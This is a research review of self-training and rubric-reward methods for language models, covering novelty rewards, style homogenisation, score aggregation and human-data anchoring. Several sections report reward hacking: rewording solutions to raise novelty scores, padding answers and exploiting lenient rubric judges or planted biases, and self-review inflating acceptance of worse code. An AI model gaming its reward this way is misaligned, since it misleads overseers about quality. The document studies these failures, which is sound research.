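A model rewarded for novelty may find it easier to reword an old solution than to find a new one. Zhou and colleagues tested whether this would work by having another model rewrite 300 solutions without changing their reasoning. The rewritten versions had an average similarity of 0.834 to the originals, compared with 0.681 for other solutions to the same problem. An exact copy would have a similarity of 1, so rewording alone covered about half the distance to another solution. The researchers conclude that rewording barely moves a solution, but this result leaves a model plenty of room to raise its novelty score without changing its method.

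Length is another concern, because longer reasoning gives two answers more room to differ. Between steps 40 and 105 of a run on MATH-500, EVOL-RL's average answer grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens, while answers under majority voting alone shrank from 524 to 488. The entropy bonus may have contributed, since such bonuses can lengthen answers, but the tests that removed parts of the method report only pass rates, so they can't show which part caused the growth. Accuracy rose over the same period, which suggests that at least some of the added reasoning was useful.

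There is some direct evidence of new solution methods after training. Zhou and colleagues had a larger model compare pairs of correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems. It judged that 11% of the pairs used different approaches before training and 22% did afterwards. The comparison covered only 25 pairs before training and 51 after, so the evidence for an increase is tentative.

The choice of encoder seems to matter less. When Zhou and colleagues replaced theirs with one from OpenAI, pass@16 on AIME 2024 fell from 43.2% to 39.7%, still far above the 27.0% without a novelty reward. DIVE's gains also remained when measured with two encoders not used for selection, and its GSM8K solutions contained more distinct sequences of equations, so it probably didn't just exploit the measures it selected for.

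However, different encoders can miss the same features. Embeddings capture little about layout, so a novelty reward based on them might produce varied reasoning that always comes in numbered steps under the same headings.

### When novelty lets in bad answers

A strong enough reward for novelty can outweigh correctness. Zhou and colleagues varied the most that novelty could add to an answer's reward, which is normally 0.5, while training on MATH-500:

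| Maximum novelty reward | MATH-500, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 79.3% | 27.0% |
| 0.5 | 79.8% | 43.2% |
| 1.0 | 77.4% | 35.7% |
| 1.5 | 59.6% | 24.0% |
| 2.0 | 36.4% | 16.4% |

At 1.5, the most unusual minority answer gets as much reward as the most typical majority answer. Above that, the bands overlap and accuracy collapses. But performance had already started to fall at 1.0, where the bands were still separate, so keeping them separate isn't enough. Too much novelty reward also reduced pass@16, which variety is supposed to improve, because variety doesn't help when all sixteen attempts are wrong.

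### Which methods have faced repeated rounds?

The experiments differ in how closely they resemble a self-training loop:

| Method | Form of training | Material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DIVE | Six separate rounds, marked against known answers | Mathematics only |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | Fixed pairs, or new pairs at every step, with outside rewards | Invented people and stories |
| EVOL-RL | Continuous updates using the model's own votes | Trained only on mathematics, with some tests on other subjects |
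| Inverse probability scaling | Continuous updates with outside rewards | Puzzles and molecules |
| Annotation anchoring | One supervised pass | Stories and open-ended requests |
| Several models on separate data | Ten separate rounds, with no judge | Wikipedia text |

EVOL-RL comes closest to self-judgement, but it scores answers by a vote on numerical results, which wouldn't work for essays. None of these experiments had a model judge its own open-ended answers over several rounds, the setting where style homogenisation is most likely.

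The pair rule from Diverse Preference Optimization would be the easiest to add to a self-rewarding loop, because the model already scores several answers to each prompt. But the original self-rewarding experiment sampled only four answers per prompt, so the top-scoring group would often have contained just one. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 100 per prompt for their story task, which gave the rule many more to choose from, but having the model judge that many in each round would take far more compute.

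## Does scoring on several dimensions prevent a single style?

A training loop that ranks answers by one overall score moves towards whichever style that score favours. One remedy is to have the judge score correctness, completeness, clarity and concision separately, so that a high score on one doesn't hide a low score on another. But training still has to reinforce some answers more than others, so developers must combine the scores. How they combine them largely determines whether more than one style can survive.

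### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose a judge gives three styles of correct answer to the same question these invented scores out of five:

| Style | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Concision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long, with headings | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Plain prose | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Short | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The usual method is a weighted sum. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form:

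$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

Here s_k is the answer's score on dimension k and w_k is that dimension's weight. The next table shows results for three sets of weights. The values in the last two columns hold if the styles start with equal shares, each round follows the ideal update at β = 0.1, and the reference model resets every round.

| Weights, in the order above | Long | Prose | Short | Winner's share after one round | After three rounds |
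| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25, 25, 25, 25% | 4.00 | **4.50** | 4.25 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 20, 50, 20, 10% | **4.50** | 4.40 | 3.80 | 73% | 95% |
| 20, 10, 20, 50% | 3.30 | 4.40 | **4.60** | 88% | 99.8% |

Scoring on several dimensions does not prevent a single style, because each set of weights on those dimensions gives one style the highest score. Changing the weights only changes which style takes over.

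A developer can instead set a minimum for each dimension and give a reward of 1 to any answer that reaches all of them and 0 to the rest. If the minimums are 5 for correctness, 3 for completeness, 4 for clarity and 2 for concision, all three styles pass. They get the same reward, so an ideal update does not change their shares. If the developer raises the minimum for concision to 3, the long style fails and almost disappears in one round, while the other two keep their relative shares. Someone still has to decide which styles are good enough, but training no longer has to favour a single best one.

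A judge's mistakes can easily break ties of this kind. Suppose the judge wrongly fails a random 5% of prose answers and 10% of short ones. Their average rewards are then 0.95 and 0.90, and at β = 0.1 this gap adds 0.5 to the log-odds of prose in every round. Starting from equal shares, prose would have 99% of the two styles' combined share after ten rounds. Taking the majority of three verdicts on each answer would reduce the reward gap to about 0.02. More judging therefore helps here, whereas it strengthened the bias's effect when the loop paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

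The third rule needs no weights. It removes an answer only if another answer dominates it, meaning the other answer scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. None of the three styles dominates another, so the rule keeps all three. It would remove a padded version of the long answer with scores of 5, 5, 3 and 1, because the original long answer dominates it.

This rule can keep too many answers. It would also keep a wrong one-line answer with scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5, because no other answer is both as clear and as concise. Requiring a minimum score for correctness would remove it. The rule also becomes less selective as the number of dimensions grows. If seven answers have unrelated scores, it keeps an average of 2.6 with two dimensions and 5.3 with four. None of the experiments described below selects answers this way.

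Some methods combine the scores more cleverly but still rank all answers on one scale. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality, much as an exam board estimates a pupil's ability from questions of varying difficulty. The method beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 1.7 points over four sets of criteria. Because it assumes that good answers differ from bad ones on a single dimension, it protects a second style no better than a weighted sum does.

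### When a dimension stops making a difference

All three styles score 5 for correctness, so that dimension adds the same amount to every total and can't affect the order. Even with 70% of the weight on correctness and 10% on each of the others, the totals are 4.6, 4.8 and 4.7, and prose still scores highest.

Under GRPO, the pressure towards prose is just as strong even though the totals are now closer together. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The long, prose and short answers therefore get −1.22, +1.22 and 0 under both sets of weights. Once a model reliably gets a kind of question right, only the remaining dimensions separate its answers' rewards, however little weight those dimensions have. Similarly, scores in Meta-Rewarding were crowded together, so length decided close comparisons.

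Researchers mostly treat saturation as a loss of training signal. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) has a model propose its own criteria and rewards it when its answers differ on them. *RARE* (2026) replaces saturated criteria with ones that check the remaining quality differences, then rescores the same answers before updating the model.

Saturation can help preserve variety because answers that meet every criterion tie, so the scores don't favour one style among them. Adding a criterion that separates those answers restores the training signal, but it may also restart the narrowing. Whether the new criterion is worth adding depends on whether it detects a real fault or just a difference in taste.

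### From one score to a rubric

Developers often replace a few broad dimensions with a rubric, a list of narrow criteria that the judge checks one by one. A rubric for a question about a baby's fever might require the answer to ask the baby's age and to say when to seek urgent care. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

Three lines of work from 2025 established this approach. According to *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Rubrics as Rewards and Rubric Anchors use rubric scores directly as rewards for reinforcement learning, while checklist feedback uses a separate checklist for each instruction. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compared its method with judges that gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10, with or without seeing a reference answer. It also tried two ways of using the criteria. In "explicit aggregation" the judge checks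 each criterion separately and a formula adds up the verdicts. In "implicit aggregation" the judge reads the whole list and gives one overall score.

Training with a rubric doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on instructions with about seven expert-written criteria each. After training, 30 of 81 answers met every criterion, up from 21, and the average answer shrank from 1,097 to 733 tokens. Criteria that test whether an answer followed specific instructions may reward added material less than criteria that list facts to include.

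### Models that grade themselves on rubrics

Kimi K2, a large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, was trained partly on its own judgments of its answers to tasks without checkable solutions. Moonshot's Kimi site gives writing a research report as a typical example. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Moonshot first trained the model to judge, using a mixture of public and in-house preference data. The model then compared pairs of its own answers against rubrics that covered qualities such as clarity and relevance. The judge's initial preferences therefore came from outside this self-training loop. Each comparison also ended in a preference for one answer, so using several criteria didn't by itself create ties.

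Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, offer a direct comparison of self-grading with a fixed grader. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and checked them against an average of 11 criteria. In one arrangement the current model did the grading, and in the other a frozen copy of the original model did. GPT-4.1 then graded the results on 1,000 harder conversations:

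| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with the frozen grader | 0.446 |
| Trained with itself as grader | 0.486 |
| The same, with more random sampling of the verdicts | 0.500 |

Self-grading did better than the frozen grader, and the model's agreement with physicians' verdicts didn't decline during training. But answers reached the limit of 6,144 tokens within 800 steps under both graders, and sooner with self-grading. The answers became more complete and took better account of context, but they also became less concise, clear and readable. Scoring each prompt on eleven separate criteria didn't prevent a general move towards long answers. Since answers also grew with the frozen grader, a changing judge can't be the only cause.

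The original model was also a lenient judge, giving its own untrained answers 0.288, about twice GPT-4.1's score for them. Ye and colleagues avoided this leniency by using GPT-4.1 for the final evaluation, but GPT-4.1 applied the same kind of criteria that the model had trained on. Later experiments with outside judges showed that a model can score high on such criteria even when its answers are worse.

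In *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 3.6-27B wrote training tasks about ethical dilemmas, wrote criteria for each task, and judged its own answers. The researchers supplied a document describing how the model should behave, and prompts that listed subject areas and risks. Each answer got two scores: the share of the task's criteria that it met, and the share of the document's eight sections that it complied with. The researchers multiplied the two scores to get the reward for reinforcement learning. An answer that scores 0.9 on the criteria and 0.5 on the document gets 0.45, whereas an average would give it 0.70.

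Reinforcement learning with this product lowered the rate of unethical actions in a simulated office test from 79.1% to 9.0%. Neither score did as well alone, and training on only the document score increased compliance with harmful requests on another test.

An alternative version of SIGMA used supervised fine-tuning and reduced the rate to 3.8%. It comes close to the threshold rule:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt.
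2. It discards every answer that fails any section of the document.
3. It keeps the remaining answer that meets the largest share of the task's criteria, choosing at random if several tie.

If several answers meet every criterion, the rule picks one at random, so it selects each style about as often as the model writes it. If no answer does, the last step works like a weighted sum and selects the highest-scoring answer. Zhang and colleagues trained the model only once on the selected answers, so the experiment doesn't show what this rule would do over many rounds.

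A model that writes its own criteria can also game the scoring by choosing criteria that its answers already meet. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) discourages trivial criteria by also scoring answers against a reference rubric. SIGMA guards against easy tasks by requiring at least one sampled answer to fail a criterion before a pair of tasks enters the training set.

### How models game a rubric

The most detailed studies of gaming use a separate model as the judge, which lets researchers compare its verdicts with those of stronger judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, and in others it was the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and asked three frontier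 models to check them. They counted a credit as false only if all three rejected it:

| Training judge | False credits, medical | False credits, science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

The judges often accepted half of a two-part requirement, or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. The stronger judge made the same kinds of errors, but far fewer of them.

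Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 higher than the original on completeness, but 2.91 lower on conciseness and 0.85 lower on factual correctness.

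Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the rubrics' weighting as a reason. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could ramble or mislead. This evidence is correlational because the researchers didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric.

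Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model also tested as a possible judge, wrongly marked 37% of medical criteria as met and 1% as unmet. A model with that error pattern would be very lenient when grading its own work.

One of the measures used by Mahmoud and colleagues could help a training loop that has no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as training teaches the model what the rubric asks for. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at around the point where the scores given by frontier models peaked, although the weak judge's own scores kept rising. That would be a useful signal to stop training, but the researchers tested it only on models trained by outside judges.

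Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases so that they would know what the model was exploiting. They trained Qwen3-4B with a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for any answer that had a chosen feature. They tried four features on two data sets, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. The odds ratio in the table is above 1 if the feature was more common among good answers than poor ones early in training.

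| Feature with a bonus | Training data | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blessing phrases | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Particular layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The feature a bias favoured began to spread sooner in training when good answers already tended to have it, because rewards for quality then reinforced it too. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is relevant to headings and extra detail, which often accompany good answers. The layout favoured by one bias spread slowly once training began to reinforce it. Qwen3-4B could produce that layout only 66% of the time even when asked to, so its slow spread may be weak evidence about how quickly simple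 lists would spread.

The damage was sometimes severe. On medical questions, training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

### Why a weighted sum pays for padding

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether long answers are the whole problem in medical advice, in which case a length limit would solve it. It concluded that length is only the means by which the problem arises, not its underlying cause. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with an outside judge and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, the kind of rubric that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is easy to find.

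| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric, the paper's method | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved their appropriateness, because the model still used the available space to meet easy criteria. The model trained on the weighted sum wrote nearly 11,000 characters in reply to "My baby has a fever" and failed both physician-written criteria.

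A weighted sum allows this because an answer can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easier ones. Before any training, the researchers checked this incentive by editing the original model's answers and rescoring them. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

ProRubric instead divides the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. With q_i equal to 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is

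$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

Here I_k is the set of criteria in group k, and w̃_k is their total weight. One failed criterion makes the product zero, so the answer scores zero for that group.

Suppose a group has one hard criterion that the model meets 10% of the time and two easy ones that it meets 50% of the time each, all independently. Under a sum with equal weights, raising any criterion's success rate by 50 percentage points adds 0.17 to the group's average reward. Under the product, the same increase adds 0.125 for the hard criterion and 0.025 for an easy one, so the model gains five times as much from improving on the hard criterion.

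ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the group's reward if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. Rewards are still summed across groups, so padding can still raise the total. After training, the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000, and their appropriateness stayed well below its original level.

Implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives one overall score, did almost as well as ProRubric. It also worked better than adding up the scores for each criterion, which fits poorly with the idea that splitting a score into dimensions protects against gaming. In science, by contrast, neither the overall score nor simple grouping helped much, and ProRubric's rewritten groups did better. In creative and other writing tasks, appropriateness rose by 16 points even when the criterion scores were simply added up.

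In another variant, an answer had to meet every criterion to earn any reward. About two-thirds of the groups of sampled answers then got identical rewards, so they gave GRPO no training signal. Strict thresholds therefore produce many ties, as in the three-style example. But in many of those groups every answer had probably failed, and ties preserve bad answers as well as good ones.

### Balancing the dimensions

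A total score can also rise while one of its parts falls. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions, including factual reliability and communication style. They trained Qwen3-4B with GPT-4.1 mini as an outside judge. The total rose throughout training, but communication style scores stagnated and conciseness scores steadily declined. Dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria dominated the total, so the model could raise its total without doing well on the others.

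For each prompt, their remedy normalises the answers' scores on each dimension separately, as GRPO normalises the total reward, and then averages the normalised scores with equal weights. Each dimension on which the answers differ therefore has the same spread before averaging, regardless of how many criteria it contains.

On Arena-Hard, the average score late in training was 67.4 with the ordinary rubric reward and 72.5 with balancing. It was only 64.8 when the dimensions had equal weights but their spread was not adjusted. A dimension with widely scattered scores can dominate a plain average, just as a dimension with many criteria dominates a sum.

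The balanced model's answers were shorter than the ordinary model's at each checkpoint, and 13% shorter at the end of training. However, they grew by 37% over the last 200 steps, almost as much as the ordinary model's, which grew by 38%.

Balancing also doesn't preserve several styles, even if it makes a better compromise between dimensions. The three styles above score +0.42 for prose, −0.20 for the long style and −0.22 for the short style. Prose again scores highest, so repeated training would concentrate on it.

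Xia and colleagues also trained a model on the score of a general preference model, with no rubric. The trained model reached 77.1 on Arena-Hard, nearly ten points above the one trained with the ordinary rubric reward. Scoring on separate dimensions therefore doesn't guarantee better chat answers, although the preference model and the benchmark's judge may favour some of the same qualities.

### Does any of this preserve variety?

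Of the five 2026 studies of gaming, Rubric Dropout comes closest to answering this question, because it reports variety as well as quality. Yang and colleagues observe that rubrics for different prompts often repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized". A model can satisfy that criterion everywhere by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary, so rubrics can directly encourage a single style across unrelated prompts.

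Dropout on the rubric hides a random part of the criteria at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. If half the criteria are hidden, a template that satisfies only one criterion gets no reward for it about half the time, while an answer that is better on many criteria gets a steadier reward. On average, though, dropout only rescales the preferences between answers. It makes exploiting one criterion less reliable but doesn't make several styles equally good.

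Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge to check the results. On medical questions with the full rubric, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table shows averages from late in training, over steps 300 to 600 for policy entropy and steps 400 to 600 for the stronger judge's scores.

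| Rubric during training | Medical, stronger judge | Science, stronger judge | Science, policy entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All criteria | 28.2% | 50.4% | 0.295 |
| About half hidden at random | 30.1% | 57.4% | 0.347 |

When one criterion is hidden, a near-duplicate can keep rewarding the same habit. A version that hid similar criteria together had slightly higher entropy, at 0.356. Hiding as many as 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also did worse than using the full rubric, perhaps because it strengthened the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

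With the full rubric, late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. This is a clear case of style homogenisation despite scoring on several dimensions. The higher entropy with dropout suggests that the model's outputs could vary more, though not necessarily in layout. The comparison also rests on one run per setting and on an outside model's judgments.

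The evidence on models that judge themselves covers quality, safety and length. In their main results, neither Ye and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. The prediction that thresholds leave room for several styles therefore rests on the theory of ties. Testing it would require running the same self-judging loop with a weighted sum and again with thresholds, and counting the layouts that remain after each round.

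## How much human data keeps the loop in place?

The original self-rewarding experiment used human-written answers in training only once, before the first round. Human anchoring adds human-written examples or human judgements to the loop, continuously or at intervals, so that part of the loop doesn't depend on the model. A large enough share of human examples can stop one style from taking over, but a very small share barely slows the process.

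Developers can replay human data from before the loop began, mix new human-written examples into each round's training set, include a few human examples in the prompt when the model generates new material, or collect fresh human verdicts to recalibrate the judge. Unlike these methods, annotation anchoring only prepares the model before self-training starts, despite its name.

Human examples can help keep a model's answers varied, while human verdicts can only correct the judge. If half of the examples are short, a model that learns to imitate them will write some short answers whatever the judge prefers. Verdicts might stop the judge from overrating long answers, but if people prefer the long answer in 60% of comparisons, a perfectly calibrated judge will too, and a loop that resets its reference model would still converge on long answers.

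### What a share of human data guarantees

Ferbach and colleagues, who proved that a loop trained only on winners converges on the top-scoring outputs, also analysed a loop that mixes real data into every round:

$$p_{t+1}(y) = h\, p_{\text{human}}(y) + (1-h)\, p_t(y)\, H_t(y)$$

Here h is the share of human data, and H_t(y) is the factor by which the judge's selection raises or lowers the probability of output y. Without a judge, this factor is 1 and, under certain conditions, human data brings the loop back to the best model of that data that the network can represent. With a judge, selection keeps pushing the model away from that point, so human data can only limit how far it moves.

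The limit applies if the judge picks each winner from K outputs and h is greater than (K − 1)/K. In every round,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{human}}) \le -\log\left(1 - \frac{(K-1)(1-h)}{h}\right)$$

The condition is demanding because it requires more than half of the data to be human if the judge compares pairs, and more than three-quarters if it picks from sets of four. The limit is also loose. With pairs and two-thirds human data, it is log 2, or about 0.69, which equals the distance between an even mix of two styles and complete collapse onto one.

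Since human data always makes up a share h of the training set, a model that learns the mixture exactly gives every output at least h times its probability in human writing. With 10% human data, a style that people use half the time can't fall below 5% of the model's outputs, even if the judge never picks it.

Anchoring doesn't stop the loop from improving. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of eʳ, the exponentiated reward, stays above its level in the human data by at least

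$$h^2(1-h)\cdot\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{human}}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where r_* is the highest reward that any output can get. This minimum is greatest when two-thirds of the data is human and shrinks to nothing as h approaches zero. But a loop with no human data pushes the reward all the way to its maximum, so for small h the formula says little about the actual gain.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the mixture on CIFAR-10, with two-thirds real images and one-third generated images that the judge had picked. The judge was a classifier that picked images by its confidence. In a loop without real images, the same classifier had made the class shares increasingly uneven. With real images, the shares stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues have no equivalent test on text.

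The theorems also hold if saved output from the initial model replaces the human data. The stability therefore comes from using data that doesn't change, and the data's human origin only determines what the loop stays close to.

### Where two styles settle

The earlier example with a long and a short style shows how much human data it takes. Suppose people use each style half the time, and selection adds 0.2 to the long style's log-odds in each round. The long style's share, p, stops changing when

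$$p = \frac{h}{2} + (1-h)\,\sigma\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.2\right)$$

The table shows the long style's share in loops that start with an even mix:

| Human data in each round | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Settles at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| 1% | 86% | 96% | 97% |
| 10% | 75% | 78% | 79% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

For the first ten rounds, a loop with 1% human data is hard to tell from one with none. But the human data does keep short answers from disappearing. They still make up nearly 3% of the total, so the judge would have a few to reward if developers later corrected it.

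The share of human data needed depends on the size of the judge's bias. With 10% human data, the long style settles at 61% if selection adds 0.05 per round, but at 92% if it adds 1. A developer who doesn't know the size of the bias can't work out the share in advance and would have to monitor the styles during training.

All of this assumes the model imitates its training data. DPO guarantees no such minimum, because it only makes a chosen answer more likely relative to a rejected one. If the model already strongly prefers the short human answer in a pair to the long rejected one, the pair has little influence on training, however few of the model's outputs are short.

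### R-Few: human examples in the prompt

Yu and colleagues tested anchoring in a self-play loop, where the model writes its own questions. Their method, R-Few (December 2025), adds a small amount of human data to R-Zero. This data is a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web.

Two copies of one model take turns at training. The challenger writes questions and the solver answers them:

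1. The challenger sees between zero and five human examples, drawn at random, and writes a new question.
2. The solver attempts the question eight times. The challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the solver's success rate, minus a penalty for repeated questions. A question that the solver gets right four times out of eight earns 1, and one it gets right seven times earns 0.25.
3. For the solver's own training, R-Few ranks the human and generated questions together by success rate and keeps those of middling difficulty. This is the curriculum. Human examples get extra weight in the reward.

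The challenger first gets a short round of supervised fine-tuning, because the base model sometimes failed to follow the required format when examples made the prompt longer. The challenger then trains for five steps and the solver for ten, and this cycle repeats until the solver has trained for 100 steps. Yu and colleagues also describe a reward for questions that resemble the human ones, but neither their reward formula nor their pseudocode includes it.

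The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. SPICE is a similar loop that bases its questions on a large collection of documents. General-Reasoner was trained on all of WebInstruct.

| Method | Human material | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few | 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
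| R-Few | 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | All of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Only the larger model came within a point of General-Reasoner using 1% of its data, which is an impressive result. With 5%, it scored 0.7 points higher than General-Reasoner, but that lead comes entirely from AMC, a set of competition problems. General-Reasoner was very slightly better on the other eight benchmarks combined.

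Yu and colleagues removed parts of the 5% version to see which mattered:

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| Challenger not trained | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| No format fine-tuning | 69.1 | 37.9 |
| No curriculum | 69.1 | 38.1 |

The paper's text gives smaller losses for the untrained challenger, 1.9 and 1.0 points, but those figures match the table row without format fine-tuning. The curriculum alone accounts for about 1.4 points of the full method's average, and R-Zero doesn't have it, so the three-point lead over R-Zero can't all be due to human data. No tested version removed only the human examples, either from the challenger's prompts or from the solver's training.

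The benefit also depended on the subject of the human examples. When Yu and colleagues sampled them from a single field, the model usually improved most in that field, although mathematics examples helped more broadly. A developer can therefore influence where the model improves by choosing the examples, but a poorly chosen set might leave some subjects without human data to limit drift.

The clearest evidence of narrowing is in the questions. R-Zero's score for variety in word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 within the first 50 steps. It then recovered, but Yu and colleagues attribute the recovery to the questions getting much longer, since a longer question contains more different word pairs. (The distinct-n ratio would usually fall as questions get longer.) R-Few's questions kept a stable length and variety. Both loops' questions became harder to answer, but Yu and colleagues think R-Zero's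 did so mainly by getting longer.

This result is encouraging, but it concerns questions for reasoning tasks and isn't direct evidence about the style of a chat model's answers. The 1% in R-Few is the share of WebInstruct that it used, whereas the 1% in the table of two styles is the share of human text in each round. If every number of examples from zero to five is equally likely, five out of six new questions follow at least one human example, so even a small pool affects most of the challenger's questions.

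### DICE: replaying old preferences

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used replay in a loop where a model judges its own chat answers. The method, DICE, starts from a model already trained with DPO and uses that model's implicit reward to score answers. In each round, the model writes 16 answers to every prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. The previous round's model serves as the reference, so biases can compound.

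DICE corrects the pairs for length before training on them. It subtracts α times each answer's length from that answer's reward, and searches for the α at which chosen and rejected answers have the same average length. In the first round, chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones without the correction, and 21 characters shorter with it. The search uses answers that have already been generated, so developers don't need a new training run for each value of α and can repeat the search in every round.

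The loop then replaces a share γ of the new pairs with pairs from the original preference data. Chen and colleagues tried five values of γ over two rounds with Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, and a γ of one half worked best. The next table shows the separate effects of this replay and the length correction after one round. The model started with a length-controlled win rate of 12.7%.

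| Replayed pairs | Length correction | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 13.3% | 2,570 |
| None | Yes | 18.9% | 2,109 |
| Half | No | 15.9% | 2,600 |
| Half | Yes | 19.0% | 1,848 |

Most of the improvement came from the length correction. Replay alone didn't shorten answers. When added to the correction, it reduced the average length further but raised the win rate by only 0.1 points. After a second round, the full method reached a win rate of 20.7%. It also raised a Llama 3 model's win rate from 18.2% to 27.6%.

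Too much replay can also hurt performance. When Zephyr trained only on the old pairs while the reference model was still updated, its win rate rose to 13.4% in the first round and fell to 4.6% in the second. Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting and stale data as causes. Llama 3 didn't have the same problem, so the risk may depend on the model.

The DICE paper calls the replayed pairs human preferences, but they came from UltraFeedback, where an AI judge gave the verdicts. DICE is therefore evidence for anchoring to a fixed outside standard, and only indirectly for anchoring to people. The method also stopped improving after three rounds, and the main results don't measure how varied the answers were.

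### Keeping the judge's standard outside the loop

Fresh verdicts are useful only if the judge would otherwise drift. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) reports such drift in models that write programs. In each round, a model generated programs, a reviewer accepted some of them, and the model trained on 5,000 of those. In some runs the reviewer was a fixed check, such as whether the program compiled. In others, the current model scored its own code.

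If r(x, c) is the probability that the reviewer accepts program c for task x, the next model learns from

$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\, r(x,c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)\, r(x,c')}$$

When the reviewer accepts all of the model's outputs at the same rate, r cancels and the loop becomes retraining without a judge. In the clearest case, self-review moved towards this, with the model giving its own programs higher and higher acceptance scores while solving fewer benchmark problems. A developer who watched only the acceptance scores would have thought the code was improving.

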